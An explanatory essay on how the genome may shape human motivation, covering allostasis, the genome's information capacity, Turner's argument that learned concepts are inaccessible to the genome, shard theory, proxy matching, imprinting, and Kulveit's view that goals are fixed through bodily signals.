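# How the genome may specify human motivation via bodily signals

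## The problem of giving goals to a brain that learns its own concepts

Motivation is whatever moves an animal to pursue some outcomes and avoid others. Some of it is innate, such as an infant's dislike of hunger and cold. But most of what adults pursue they first had to learn about, and the genome is fixed at conception, before any learning. How the genome can shape desires for these learned things is unsettled, and neuroscientists and artificial intelligence researchers have proposed several conflicting answers.

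A newborn, for instance, has no concept of bread, and none of shops or money either. Thirty years later the same person, hungry on a Sunday morning, will cross a town to buy a loaf. Something in the genome had to make that likely. It can hardly have been a description of bread, because a child with the same genome who grew up on rice or cassava would cross town for those instead. A better guess would include an alarm that grows as the body's fuel runs down, some way for the brain to register that eating quiets it, and a capacity to learn which places and actions lead to eating. It might also include a taste for sweet or starchy things, which would make bread attractive to someone who is not hungry at all. The rival accounts disagree about how much of the work each of these does. (When biologists write that a genome "specifies" a goal they mean nothing deliberate. Animals whose DNA built useful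 wants left more descendants.)

### Sensing and regulating the body

The hungry person relies on two kinds of sensing. Interoception is the brain's sensing of the body's state, such as hunger, thirst, temperature and heartbeat. Exteroception is the sensing of the outside world through senses such as sight, hearing and smell, which the person uses to find the bakery. In *Predictive regulation and human design*, Peter Sterling lists nutrient levels, the concentration of the body's fluids and sexual state among the things internal sensors track, and light, danger and opportunities for food, shelter and sex among those external sensors track. Both kinds of sensor track temperature, since the skin detects cold air and sensors deeper in the body detect the warmth of the blood.

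In the textbook account, the body uses its internal readings for homeostasis, which means keeping a bodily variable within a workable range by correcting deviations. A household thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with a set point, the value towards which a control system pushes a variable, and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. Similarly, when a meal raises blood glucose, the pancreas releases insulin, muscle and fat take up the glucose, and the level returns to about 90 milligrams per decilitre.

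Sterling, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks this account gets regulation backwards. In 1988 he and the biologist Joseph Eyer coined "allostasis" for the alternative, in which the brain regulates the body by forecasting its needs and acting before a deviation occurs. In a chapter for Schulkin's collection *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation* (2004), he points out that the sight, smell and taste of food trigger a release of insulin well before glucose from the meal reaches the blood, which keeps the rise in blood glucose small. Anticipation can also raise blood glucose. In members of the Harvard football team waiting for a game to start, it rose so high that glucose spilled into their urine.

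Sterling's main evidence against the set point is a record of one healthy adult's blood pressure, plotted every five minutes for 24 hours. It hovered around 110/70 for two hours, fell to 80/50 as the man dozed in a lecture, and jumped to 150/70 when somebody jabbed him with a pin. It reached 170/90 during sex and sank to about 70/40 in sleep. In the morning it rose almost as high as during sex and stayed high for hours. If 110/70 were a set point disturbed only by occasional alarms, the pressure should seldom drop far below it, but it was below that level for about as long as it was above. Sterling concludes that 110/70 is only the pressure that meets the most common level of demand.

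One man's trace is weak evidence for a general theory, and Sterling grants that the mammalian brain tolerates only small changes in its oxygen, glucose and temperature. Many physiologists who adopted his term, allostasis, also kept the set point and treated allostasis as something that adjusts it. This dispute matters less for motivation than for medicine, because a brain that acts ahead of need has to know what is coming whether or not there is a set point. *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control* (Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues, 2022) treats interoception as a running model of conditions inside the body, and allostasis as a control problem that depends on that model. The brain also needs knowledge of the outside world, since the sight of a loaf of bread can prepare the body for glucose only in someone who has learned what bread is.

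### From regulation to wanting

Animals do much of their bodily regulation through behaviour. An animal saves energy by moving somewhere warmer before it cools, and saves salt and water by moving somewhere cooler before it sweats. Sterling's *Allostasis* (2012) describes the brain as keeping "shopping lists" of growing needs for warmth, food, salt and water. A growing need motivates people through an unpleasant feeling, roughly anxiety, that persists until they meet the need. Meeting it brings a pleasure that fades quickly, which leaves room for the next need. *Threat 1*, a note on the website of the book *How Emotions Are Made*, uses the word "motivation" for the step from anticipating a need for glucose to looking for food.

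The brain learns from reward, a signal that makes the thoughts or actions leading to it more likely in future. According to Sterling, when an action turns out better than the brain predicted, certain neurons release a pulse of dopamine, which helps the brain store the memory and repeat the behaviour. A hungry toddler who chews a crust and finds it better than expected will reach for crusts again. The reward signal can carry very little information. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) compares it with the scoring in AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess at a superhuman level. AlphaZero developed its whole strategy, including its openings and sacrifices, from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing.

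An innate drive, such as thirst, is a motive triggered by a circuit that the genome specifies, so it can arise without learning. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or the urge to breathe, and in one case something like the experience of social isolation. The social isolation result suggests that innate drives may extend beyond maintaining the body.

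A drive contains no information about where to go. That information comes from the world model, the learned internal picture of how things are and what would follow from an action. The adult's world model contains the bakery, its opening hours, the bridge on the way and the fact that shopkeepers accept coins, none of which was there at birth. Some researchers go further and hold that large parts of the brain learn from scratch, meaning that they start with no usable content and get all their concepts from experience.

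Four parts of the brain come up repeatedly in this debate. The hypothalamus, a small region at the brain's base, regulates hunger, thirst, temperature, sleep and reproduction. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, controls breathing, arousal and fixed movement patterns such as swallowing. The cortex, the folded outer sheet, stores and updates learned models of the world. The insula, a patch of cortex in a deep fold on each side of the brain, receives signals about the state of the body, so it is one place where hunger could become linked to the learned idea of bread.

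In a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Chen and Macosko find a sign of this division of labour in recent atlases of the cells of the mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum hold the most neurons, but the hypothalamus and brainstem hold far more distinct types of neuron. They propose that a learning region grows by repeating the same module, while every reflex or drive needs purpose-built cells. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the same idea as a teacher that evolution built into the brain beside the learner. The atlases fit that picture well, but we can't tell what the cells compute just by counting their types.

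### How much the genome can hold

One might hope to settle the matter by arithmetic. DNA has four letters, so each base pair carries 2 bits of information, and the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs:

3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes.

(A figure of 3 gigabytes also circulates. It comes from counting a whole byte for each base pair, as readers of the forum post *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* pointed out.)

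For the brain, Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, starts from about 10¹¹ neurons with some 1,000 synapses (connections between neurons) each, which makes 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 trillion. Picking out the target of one synapse among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The full list therefore needs

10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes.

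The genome is roughly 600,000 times too small to list the brain's connections, even if it encoded nothing else. Zador rounds this to "at least six orders of magnitude", while *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives five to six for the cortex alone. Counting both parents' copies of the genome would double the capacity, and recording the strength of each synapse would require a few more bits per connection, but the genome would still be far too small.

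Small animals do not have this problem. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a complete table of which connects to which would take about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold 200 million. Its wiring is largely the same from one individual to the next. The human genome cannot list the brain's connections in this way.

The genome can still build specific circuits, because a short rule can produce a lot of wiring. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size. Shuvaev and colleagues asked whether short rules could also produce useful wiring. They used an artificial network with about 600,000 connection strengths for recognising handwritten digits. A much smaller network, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, represented the genome. It took the labels of any two neurons in the large network as input and output the strength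 of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small one to its connection strengths, rebuilt the large one from the small one's output, and repeated the process.

A large network built this way at 322-fold compression correctly identified 94 per cent of unseen digits before any training of its own. A randomly wired network scores 10 per cent and a fully trained one about 98. At 1,038-fold compression, the network still scored 79 per cent before training. Shuffling the connection strengths reduced accuracy to chance, so accuracy depended on how those strengths were arranged.

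Living animals also show that complicated behaviour can be inherited. Zador describes how different species of deer mice dig different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their biological parents. Mice also react defensively to a looming shape overhead without having to learn that it is dangerous. The argument from the genome's size alone is therefore no reason to think that the genome doesn't specify what animals should pursue.

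Bread remains a harder case than digits or burrows. In the digit network, each pixel always arrives at the same input neuron and each answer always leaves by the same output neuron, so a wiring rule can specify connections to both. A concept learned through experience has no such fixed location. The compressed wiring also didn't help with a related task, sorting pictures of clothing, which the network learned somewhat more slowly than from a random start. Shuvaev and colleagues do report better transfer from more complex tasks.

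Evolution often seems to have specified a general tendency or ability in the genome and left the details to learning. In Zador's example, a fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees but would have to learn where its own groves are. Young rats form a map of space on their first trip out of the nest, so the ability to map is innate, though the content of each map depends on where the rat is.

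*Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* draws a stronger conclusion from the same facts, arguing that the genome needs to encode only a way of turning information from the environment into a brain. If parents reliably show their children pictures of bears, every child will develop a concept of bears with almost no DNA devoted to it. This is a good reason not to treat the genome's 750 megabytes as a limit on what people can reliably come to have in common. But explaining how everyone gets a concept of bears doesn't explain why anyone would care about them.

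The genome is also only loosely comparable to a short program, because the effect of a given sequence depends heavily on context. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* describes how cells switch genes on and off in response to their neighbours and surroundings, through hundreds of thousands or even millions of regulatory stretches of DNA. A count of the genome's bits measures only the sequence and leaves out this context.

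### Three questions about the loaf

Discussions of inherited motivation tend to run together three questions that can have separate answers.

For the person crossing town, the genome might specify a target for the body's energy supply, a liking for certain tastes, a reflex such as sucking, or only the general settings of a learning system. It could specify hundreds of separate drives or very few.

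A shortage of fuel could reach the learning brain as a feeling from inside the body, a reward when food touches the tongue, or a shift of attention towards the smell of baking. A theorist who thinks the genome specifies a great deal about motivation may still think that nearly all of it reaches the brain through the body.

An adult who isn't hungry may still want bread from a particular bakery, or the money to buy it. Some process has to transfer value from the original hunger signal to these things, and theories differ on whether that process is reward learning, prediction or something else. They also differ on whether a learned want can become independent of the signal that gave rise to it.

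Proposed answers combine innate machinery and learning in different ways. Defenders of evolved modularity hold that most of the mind's machinery is innate and that learning mainly adjusts it and supplies it with data. Alex Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that the genome cannot encode where a learned concept will end up in the brain, so it can hardwire only fairly simple circuitry, and people's values must grow out of learning. A reply to Turner's post holds that the genome gets around this with a proxy, a simple innate detector that roughly picks out the right learned concept early on and is then replaced by it. In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit proposes what can be called the bodily-signal view, in which the genome specifies most goals in terms of interoceptive variables that older control systems already regulated, and the brain learns what in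 the world affects them. Steven Byrnes argues that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many innate drives, including social ones, and train the rest of the brain with rewards and other teaching signals.

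## The view that the genome cannot reach learned concepts, and the replies

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, posted in July 2022, Alex Turner argues that a child's DNA can't contain directions for wiring fear to the idea of death, because the DNA is settled years before the child has that idea. He came to this view through a similar problem in AI. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn what a tree is from its training data, so the programmer might write a function that looks inside the trained network and counts the trees the AI believes exist. But a programmer who has to write the function before training starts can't know which parts of the network will represent trees, or how.

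He calls this difficulty information inaccessibility. Laid out as premises, with one that he leaves implicit, the argument runs:

1. People learn concepts such as death and family from experience. The cortex probably holds these concepts, and it probably starts out randomly wired.
2. Brains differ in where and how they store a learned concept, so the genome can't anticipate either. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person.
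3. An innate circuit can respond to a thought only if the genome can say in advance which cells will encode that thought.

Therefore the genome cannot build a circuit that fires when a person is thinking about death and stays silent otherwise.

This conclusion is narrower than the post's title. Turner accepts that genes help shape the whole adult brain, including its concept of death, much as a programmer's choices shape everything in a trained network. He denies only that the genome can supply a detector for the concept. His list of thoughts without innate detectors includes seeking power, cheating on a partner, suspecting a scam, noticing that someone has higher status, and sunk costs (money or effort already spent, which tempts people to persist with a bad plan). If he is right, nobody can explain these values and biases with a dedicated circuit that recognises the situation and produces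 the response.

Turner makes an exception for the senses. The genome builds the optic nerve, so it can "know" where signals from the eye will enter the brain. An innate circuit connected to the retina's output cells could respond to a simple pattern, such as a cute face, and release reward. In the same way, the genome could attach reward to sweetness on the tongue, though not to the idea of a bakery. (Jan Kulveit's reply to Turner starts from signals that come from inside the body.)

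Simple sensory biases might explain a good deal. One participant in the discussion of Turner's post pointed out that more recent research traces the common fear of snakes and spiders to a bias in vision, whereas psychologists used to attribute it to a fear system with built-in targets. People pay extra attention to snake-like shapes, so they have more chances to learn to fear them.

### The trilemma and the argument from blindness

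Turner sums up the possibilities in a trilemma. At least one of these must be true:

- Information inaccessibility is a problem that AI developers can overcome, and the genome overcame it.
- The genome overcame it in some way that AI developers can't copy.
- The genome cannot directly address the vast majority of interesting human thoughts and concepts.

Turner defends the last of these. The difference between the other two matters for building AI, but both imply that the genome does reach learned concepts. A mix is also possible. One commenter guessed that the genome reaches about half the items on Turner's list, including power, family and status, through rough cues.

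One objection to the second premise is that human brains have similar layouts. Nearly everyone who can see develops edge detectors in the same region at the back of the cortex. Shape detectors might form in a predictable place relative to these, and the concept of a person in a predictable place relative to both. If so, the genome could specify a neural connection to that place.

In reply, Turner cites people who have been blind from birth. Their brains develop very different functional areas, so their concept of a person probably forms somewhere else, and a hardwired connection to the usual location would miss it. If that connection were an important cause of caring about other people, people born blind would care less, and Turner assumes they don't. So either the connection does not exist or it is not an important cause of caring about others.

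This is a good argument against a single fixed wire, but it rules out less than Turner thinks. One critic objected that nobody knows how the brain's physical layout relates to the computations it performs, so a rearranged cortex might leave the concept of a person where a circuit could still reach it. There might also be several wires. A blind baby hears voices and feels arms around it, so circuits attached to hearing or touch could replace the ones that respond to faces in a sighted baby. And as Turner grants, the argument applies only to circuits that find a concept by its position.

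He originally put the chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about people at under 4 per cent. After talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he gave an 8 per cent chance to a slightly different claim, that the genome reaches several interesting kinds of thought. In late August 2022 he lowered his estimate to 3 per cent, partly because of an old dispute about why chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, and Daniel Lehrman replied that Kuo's research had traced it back to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. Lehrman's point that the word "innate" stops people from asking how a behaviour develops is fair, but it has little bearing on whether the genome can reach a learned concept.

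Turner made a much larger revision in October 2024, raising his estimate to 30 per cent because of gradient routing. This technique lets programmers control which part of a neural network learns from which training examples, and so roughly where the network stores a particular kind of knowledge. If the genome could similarly steer learning about people towards one patch of cortex, it could specify approximately where the concept would be. Turner says it isn't clear that the genome can or does do this, but he now thinks it possible. The second premise is therefore much less secure than it looked in 2022.

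### Shard theory

If the genome can't connect fear to the idea of death, something else has to explain why nearly everyone fears it. Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, proposed an answer in September 2022 under the name shard theory. They hold that human values are collections of learned tendencies, each active in certain situations, and that these grow out of crude, innate reward circuits. A shard is one such collection. (A critique from behaviour genetics, *The heritability of human values*, challenges the theory on the ground that genes influence adult values.)

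The toddler learned to reach for crusts because their taste releases reward. As her world model grows, thoughts of the bread bin and then of the bakery also come before the taste, and they acquire some of its appeal. The reward strengthened whichever cells had just been active, wherever they were, so no circuit had to find her concept of bread.

Under this theory, the genome has to specify relatively little. A comment on *The heritability of human values* estimates that describing the innate reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. These are guesses, and a short description can produce a lot of useful wiring, as when Shuvaev and colleagues grew a digit-recognising network from a much smaller one. Still, the gap makes it unlikely that the genome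 lists adult desires one by one.

Shard theory also has a simple account of the fear of death. Somebody who cares about friends, food and plans for next summer can work out that death would end all of them. One defender of the theory compares this with having an arm turned into a balloon animal, which nearly everyone would hate even though evolution can't have prepared anyone for it.

It is harder to explain why people's values are so similar. We might expect crude rewards acting on very different childhoods to produce very different adults, yet most people come to care about their families. Turner himself called this a puzzle in his July post. One reader guessed that compassion begins with an innate tendency to attend to sounds like a baby's cry, then spreads to other kinds of suffering. Such guesses are compatible with shard theory, but the theory can't explain why a particular value is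 common without a list of them and evidence for each.

### Proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, another participant in the discussion, thinks evolution solved information inaccessibility many times, because whenever it added circuits that learn, they had to work with the innate circuits already there. Cannell calls the general solution proxy matching.

The process begins with a crude innate detector for a simple cue. Early on, the detector fires mostly when the real target is present. Meanwhile, the learning part of the brain builds a much better representation of the target. This representation tends to be active at the same time as the detector, so the brain strengthens the connection between them. Eventually the learned representation can trigger the innate response by itself, and the crude detector is no longer needed.

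On this account, the third premise of Turner's argument is false. The genome doesn't have to specify where a concept is stored if the brain can identify the concept by what is active at the same time. The innate detector can also be quite poor, because it only has to distinguish the right learned representation from the others that exist at that early stage. It doesn't have to match the finished concept.

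Cannell applies the idea to many motives. Innate face detectors and responses to body shape could attach sexual attraction to the learned concept of a person. Childhood familiarity could identify siblings and suppress attraction to them, which would explain why this suppression often fails between relatives raised apart. The brain might estimate kinship more generally by how much circuitry it devotes to modelling someone, since people usually know their relatives best.

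The most elaborate case is jealousy. Once someone is attracted to a particular person, other innate circuits could respond to signs that this person is interested in somebody else, such as smiles, laughter, touch and where they look. Together these might single out the learned thought that the person I desire is attracted to someone else.

Cannell supports his view with cases in which motives misfire. People are aroused by pictures and get angry at inanimate objects, as one would expect if a crude cue had started the process. But shard theorists expect the same mistakes, because they also think crude cues start the learning. The misfires therefore don't favour Cannell over Turner, though they are good evidence against a precise innate detector for the finished concept.

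Turner objected that he couldn't think of a proxy that would work for abstract concerns. Nearly everyone minds being cheated, but cheating has no particular look or sound. He considered physiological anger as one candidate and found it implausible. Cannell's account of jealousy shows how several cues might combine to pick out something fairly abstract, but it is a hypothesis about how the circuits could work, and he cites no experiment that traces them.

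### What a chick learns when it follows its mother

Imprinting in young birds is the clearest case of a simple innate cue leading to a specific learned attachment, and both sides claim it. In Cannell's version it goes like this:

1. A chick hatches with an innate detector for something like a large, persistent, nearby moving object. In normal conditions that is almost always a parent.
2. The detector makes the chick follow the object.
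3. While the chick follows, the learning part of its brain builds up a detailed representation of this particular bird.
4. The representation becomes connected to the innate tendency to follow.
5. Once this early period has passed, the chick follows only its parent, or a very good imitation.

The third and fourth steps depend on the chick's early surroundings. If the first suitable object is a person or a glider, the chick can become attached to that instead, so the innate detector isn't a detector for mothers.

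In early studies, Eckhard Hess found that the more a hatchling had run after a target, the stronger its attachment, as measured by its behaviour towards the target after the sensitive period had closed. This is possibly because a bird whose mother is hard to keep up with needs a stronger tendency to follow. The result also suggests that the bird's own actions matter, as they would if following were rewarding and reward strengthened the habit. But a bird that runs harder probably keeps the target in view for longer, which would also give Cannell's two circuits more time to become connected.

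Cannell counts imprinting as access to a concept because the older chick ends up with a learned representation of its mother, at a location the genome could not have specified in advance, and an innate drive responds to it. When a reader questioned whether this amounted to reliably locating a concept, Cannell replied that it is reliable as long as the early environment is reasonably normal.

Turner argued that imprinting does not depend on information the genome cannot access. The innate circuit that starts imprinting in chicks responds to movement and size, which reach the brain through the eyes, and he had already said that the genome can use sensory inputs. Pope agreed that the genome can influence what animals learn in this way, and stressed how imprecise the circuit is.

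They agree about almost everything the chick does. What divides them is the job the innate detector has during learning, and another commenter described two possibilities:

- The detector helps to attach the innate drive to a learned concept. The drive then responds to the concept itself, and decisions depend partly on it.
- The detector only releases reward. The brain learns a concept of its mother because the concept is useful for getting that reward, and the chick follows her because following has paid off.

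The commenter suspected that brains do both. An experiment might separate them by removing the reward. If following is only a rewarded habit, it should then fade, while a drive attached to the concept of the mother should last longer. Even a clear result would apply only to a concept that begins with a visible object, and a chick's recognition of its mother is very different from a person's idea of death.

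Steven Byrnes also gives imprinting a central place in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. He describes the task as connecting the "symbols" in a learned world model to the right innate social reactions, and he explains imprinting by circuits in the hypothalamus or brainstem. In a discussion of how such a circuit could train the cortex, one suggestion was to have the cortex learn to predict when the crude detector will fire. Cannell thought this would probably also need strong prior assumptions about the target. Otherwise the cortex might learn to copy the detector, including its mistakes, and a chick would keep following anything large that moved.

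### Specifying a concept by examples

Another reply, which grew out of an exchange at EleutherAI, a community of AI researchers, is that the genome could identify a concept by examples it must respond to. In a deliberately simple illustration, the genome stores ten compressed pictures of trees. When the brain has matured, some process finds the neuron that responds most strongly to all ten and connects it to an innate circuit. The neuron's location doesn't have to be known in advance. The pictures only have to identify the concept, not define exactly what counts as a tree, because the brain has already learned that.

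The commenter didn't think the genome literally stores pictures. They applied the idea to death, describing it as something that follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other people or animals unable to do anything. None of these descriptions is precise, but together they might fit one learned concept better than any other.

Turner's side objected that the descriptions themselves use concepts a child has to learn, such as serious illness, so the genome would first have to locate those. They also argued that children often need to be told that death is bad and that the dead person hasn't just gone far away. If an innate aversion needed only the concept of death to take effect, it should appear as soon as the child understood what death was. Their last objection was that concepts of death vary between cultures.

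The objection about variation between cultures is the weakest of these. As the proposal's author replied, even people who believe in ghosts agree that a dead lion can't kill you, and the method requires agreement only on such central cases. The objection about children is stronger. The author conceded that the fear of death might come from other fears instead of having its own connection, but still thought that some of those other fears were abstract and that the genome might specify them by examples.

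The proposal also lacks a plausible way to run the search, because something would have to present the stored examples to the mature brain and compare the responses of a vast number of cells. It would be more natural for an innate detector to mark examples as the person encounters them, but this would again be proxy matching.

The two ideas are close, as a suggestion about family shows. The genome could build a face detector and have the brain store the face it sees most often in early childhood, or the faces of people who smell like amniotic fluid. Either method would usually pick out a parent, in some cases an adoptive one. Turner accepted that the genome could do this, but he did not think it would locate the learned concept of family.

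Turner and the proposal's author turned out to disagree less than they had first thought. Turner did not say that specification by examples was impossible, and he gave a 4 to 8 per cent chance that methods of this kind explain a significant part of human thought. The proposal's author expected the genome to specify only a few things this way, with many others emerging from how those few interact.

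### A coarse innate model of the world

Vanessa Kosoy denies the first premise, that people have to learn all the relevant concepts. She proposes that the genome supplies a rough model of the world that already contains a few concepts, including "other humans". Reward depends on the state of this model, and learning fills in the details.

Her proposal models the world as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent can't see the world's state directly. Actions change the state, and observations give clues about it. Kosoy adds a feature from infra-Bayesianism, a framework she explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). Standard theories of learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world correctly, but the real world is far too complicated for that. Infra-Bayesianism is meant to let an agent learn anyway, by allowing a hypothesis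 to describe some features of the world and leave the rest open.

Leaving out the uncertainty, the arrangement is easy to write down. Let *s* be a state in the detailed model that a person has learned, and let φ(*s*) be the corresponding state in the rough innate model. The reward is then

R(*s*) = r(φ(*s*)),

where r is a rule that the genome specifies for the rough states. Two detailed states that look the same in the rough model earn the same reward. A child who learns that people are made of cells gets a new and more detailed *s*, but φ still maps it to "there is a person here", and the child goes on caring about people. This would explain something that Turner found puzzling, which is why people's values usually survive big changes in how they understand the world.

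The model leaves out how the brain obtains φ, which is now the hard part of the problem. The genome would have to provide a working concept of "other humans" and keep everything the person later learns connected to it.

When Turner asked for evidence, Kosoy gave mathematical reasons. She thinks that there is a simple theory of agency, that it should explain how an agent can have goals about things other than its own sensations, and that her model fits the rest of that theory better than any alternative she knows. Turner's side replied that a brain could learn to behave as such a theory describes without the genome specifying it. Kosoy's argument doesn't draw on observations of brains, so for now it shows only that an innate model could give an agent such goals.

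### What "directly specified" means

Ngo raised a different worry, which was that he found it hard to tell whether the disagreement was about brains or only about words. Someone else might use "direct specification" for what Turner regards as indirect influence. Turner's best example of the distinction is vision. Nearly everyone develops cells that detect edges, but Turner thinks this happens because edge detectors are useful for seeing. He therefore considers them a reliable result of learning, which the genome specifies only indirectly.

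Kosoy thinks the phrase is ill-defined. Given the right code, anything can specify anything else, because all the missing information can go into the code. She suggested asking how a trait depends on genes and surroundings. Suppose a genome *g* and an environment *e* together produce a brain *f*(*g*, *e*), and *h* picks out a property of that brain, such as how much its owner cares about status. One can then compare two quantities:

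I(*g*; *h*(*f*(*g*, *e*))) and I(*e*; *h*(*f*(*g*, *e*))).

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one thing by knowing another. If you can learn more about people's concern for status from their genomes than from their upbringings, the first number will be larger. Kosoy tentatively thinks that most of what matters comes from the genes, because people are broadly similar.

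That similarity is a problem for her measure. If every human had the same genes for fearing heights, you would learn nothing new about whether a person feared heights from their genome, and the first number would be zero. The measure picks up the causes of differences between people, but the dispute is mostly about what people have in common. Kosoy also suggests asking whether it would be harder to change the trait by altering the genome or the environment. This works better because the alterations could include ones that no living person has.

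Another commenter proposed looking for a genetic change that affects one value and nothing else, a test that doesn't require defining "direct". If a gene's only observable effect were to change how its carriers thought about seeking power, the genome would have precise control over that concept, however indirect the mechanism. The commenter acknowledged that it would be difficult to show that the gene had no other effects.

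Even a successful result might not settle the dispute with Turner. He has discussed mathematical ability, which runs in families although evolution had little reason to build a circuit for mathematics. Genes might instead adjust how fast neurons learn, or how they first connect, in a region of cortex that people usually end up using for mathematics. A gene could affect concern for power in the same way, without any circuit that detects thoughts about power. The test would show that the genome can influence a particular value, but researchers would still have to trace the circuit to find out how.

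## The view that goals are fixed in bodily signals

Alex Turner makes an exception for the senses, because the genome can connect innate circuits to the eyes and the tongue. This exception also covers sensors inside the body. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, thinks the genome specifies most human goals through these internal signals. If he is right, the genome only had to make people feel hunger, and each person could then learn that bread relieves it. The genome did not also have to locate the concept of food in the brain.

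### Seeing a lion

Kulveit published an early version of the idea in a 2018 essay, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*. He warned that he had no formal training in cognitive neuroscience and was very unsure how minds work, but said that if he could make only one bet, it would be on this model.

The essay builds on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and uses its errors to correct itself. It also uses active inference, which extends the theory to action. Kulveit later gave an example in a 2024 interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Suppose someone predicts that she will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but her hand is empty. She can remove the error by changing the prediction or by picking up the cup. Kulveit considers predictive processing fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists and active inference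 much less so.

The 2018 essay suggests that motives often come from something like subprograms in the brain. Each tracks a variable, predicts a desirable value for it, and signals an error when the actual value differs. Some variables, such as hunger, are simple, while others, such as social status, take a lot of computation to track.

The body enters the essay as part of an account of emotion. When a person sees a lion, Kulveit thinks, roughly this happens:

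1. The higher levels of the brain, which hold learned concepts, recognise a lion.
2. Lower levels respond by changing the state of the body, partly by releasing chemicals.
3. The brain senses these changes through interoception.
4. The higher levels combine this sensation with everything else they represent. The result is an emotional state, which may eventually become conscious.

Kulveit compares the signal returning from the body to sensory data. He guesses that such bodily responses are how genes insert a reward signal into the whole system.

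William James put the events in a similar order in 1884, when he argued that people who meet a bear feel afraid because they tremble, not the other way round. More recently, the neuroscientist Anil Seth has proposed that emotions arise from the brain's predictions about what is causing its interoceptive signals. In *How Emotions Are Made*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain interprets these signals using learned concepts, so a racing heart can be fear in one setting and excitement in another. All three were explaining what emotions are. Kulveit makes the further claim that the genome uses bodily signals to specify what people pursue, which could be false even if one of their theories were true.

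The lion example in the 2018 essay also doesn't explain how recognising a lion sets off an old bodily response, given that people have to learn what a lion is. Turner raised the same problem four years later.

Kulveit returned to the subject in October 2019, in an exchange about whether human values can be reduced to minimising prediction error. He objected that this oversimplified his model by ignoring the signal that enters through interoception, but he agreed that evolution inserts "false predictions" into the brain (*All of Jan Kulveit's Comments + Replies*). Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who did most to develop active inference, calls these fixed priors, a term Kulveit dislikes.

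### The argument from evolutionary order

In a July 2022 comment on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Kulveit explains why genes would work through the body. An elephant grows from one cell into something like a quadrillion, which reliably form the same body shape. Drawing on the work of the biologist Michael Levin, Kulveit argues that this would be impossible without regulatory circuits and ways of specifying complicated goals. He also points out that many organisms with no neurons look for food, avoid danger and reproduce. He concludes that evolution must have had ways of specifying most of the goals that matter for survival before it produced a large learning brain.

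When such a brain evolved, the older systems were already keeping the body in useful states. Kulveit thinks the obvious step was to connect the new brain to these systems rather than start again from raw sensory inputs. The learning brain would then receive the variables they regulate as interoception, and would learn to predict them and to act on whatever affects them.

Kulveit told Filan that the older systems are like perhaps 50,000 lines of computer code that run the immune system and release various chemicals into the blood. Evolution only has to connect the new brain to this code at some really important variables, without translating all of it. He presented this as his guess about the "big evolutionary story".

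Biologists have good evidence that the brain's older systems still matter. *How to evolve a brain* (2022) describes circuits in the brainstem that control breathing, heartbeat and the daily cycle, and others that adjust behaviour to the state of the body. According to *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026), mammals elaborated older circuits and added new ones without replacing what was there, so many ancient circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord remain essential. Even the cortex influences behaviour through older motor centres beneath it.

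It is less clear that the older systems dealt mainly with the body. A bacterium finds sugar by detecting whether its concentration in the surrounding water is rising, which is information about the outside world. Cisek (2021), in *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates*, proposes that vertebrate brains consist of parallel control systems, each guiding particular kinds of action. One of the older ones, in the midbrain, chooses between approaching and escaping. An animal can't make that choice well without sensing what is in front of it. The order in which brains evolved is a good reason to expect the genome to reuse old control systems, but many of those systems probably responded to sights and smells as well as to the state of the body.

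### Putting on a sweater

A brain that only tried to predict its inputs would have no particular reason to keep the animal alive. Kulveit told Filan that such a brain would explore a little to learn where its inputs came from, and otherwise try to make its surroundings more predictable. A fixed prior, which is an expectation set by evolution that experience does not revise, is meant to solve this problem because the animal must act to fulfil it.

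Body temperature is Kulveit's main example. The brain receives signals about the body's temperature and expects it to stay normal. If this were an ordinary expectation, a person whose temperature fell could come to expect the lower temperature. Because the expectation is fixed, the prediction error continues until she warms up.

Over the years, she also learns that she usually wears a sweater or a jacket when it is about 10 degrees Celsius outside. If she expects to be wearing a sweater outdoors, she will also predict that she'll pick one up on the way out, and under active inference she makes this prediction come true by picking it up. Her belief about her own habits has become something like a goal, and it leads her to take a sweater before she feels cold.

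Kulveit thinks the connection to the innate expectation is needed mainly to start this process. Afterwards, a person can follow sensible habits that evolution never had to specify, though the body probably keeps correcting them. If someone who habitually wears a sweater moves to the tropics, the sweater will soon make her uncomfortably hot, and she'll stop expecting to wear it. A habit that had become fully independent of the body would be harder to lose.

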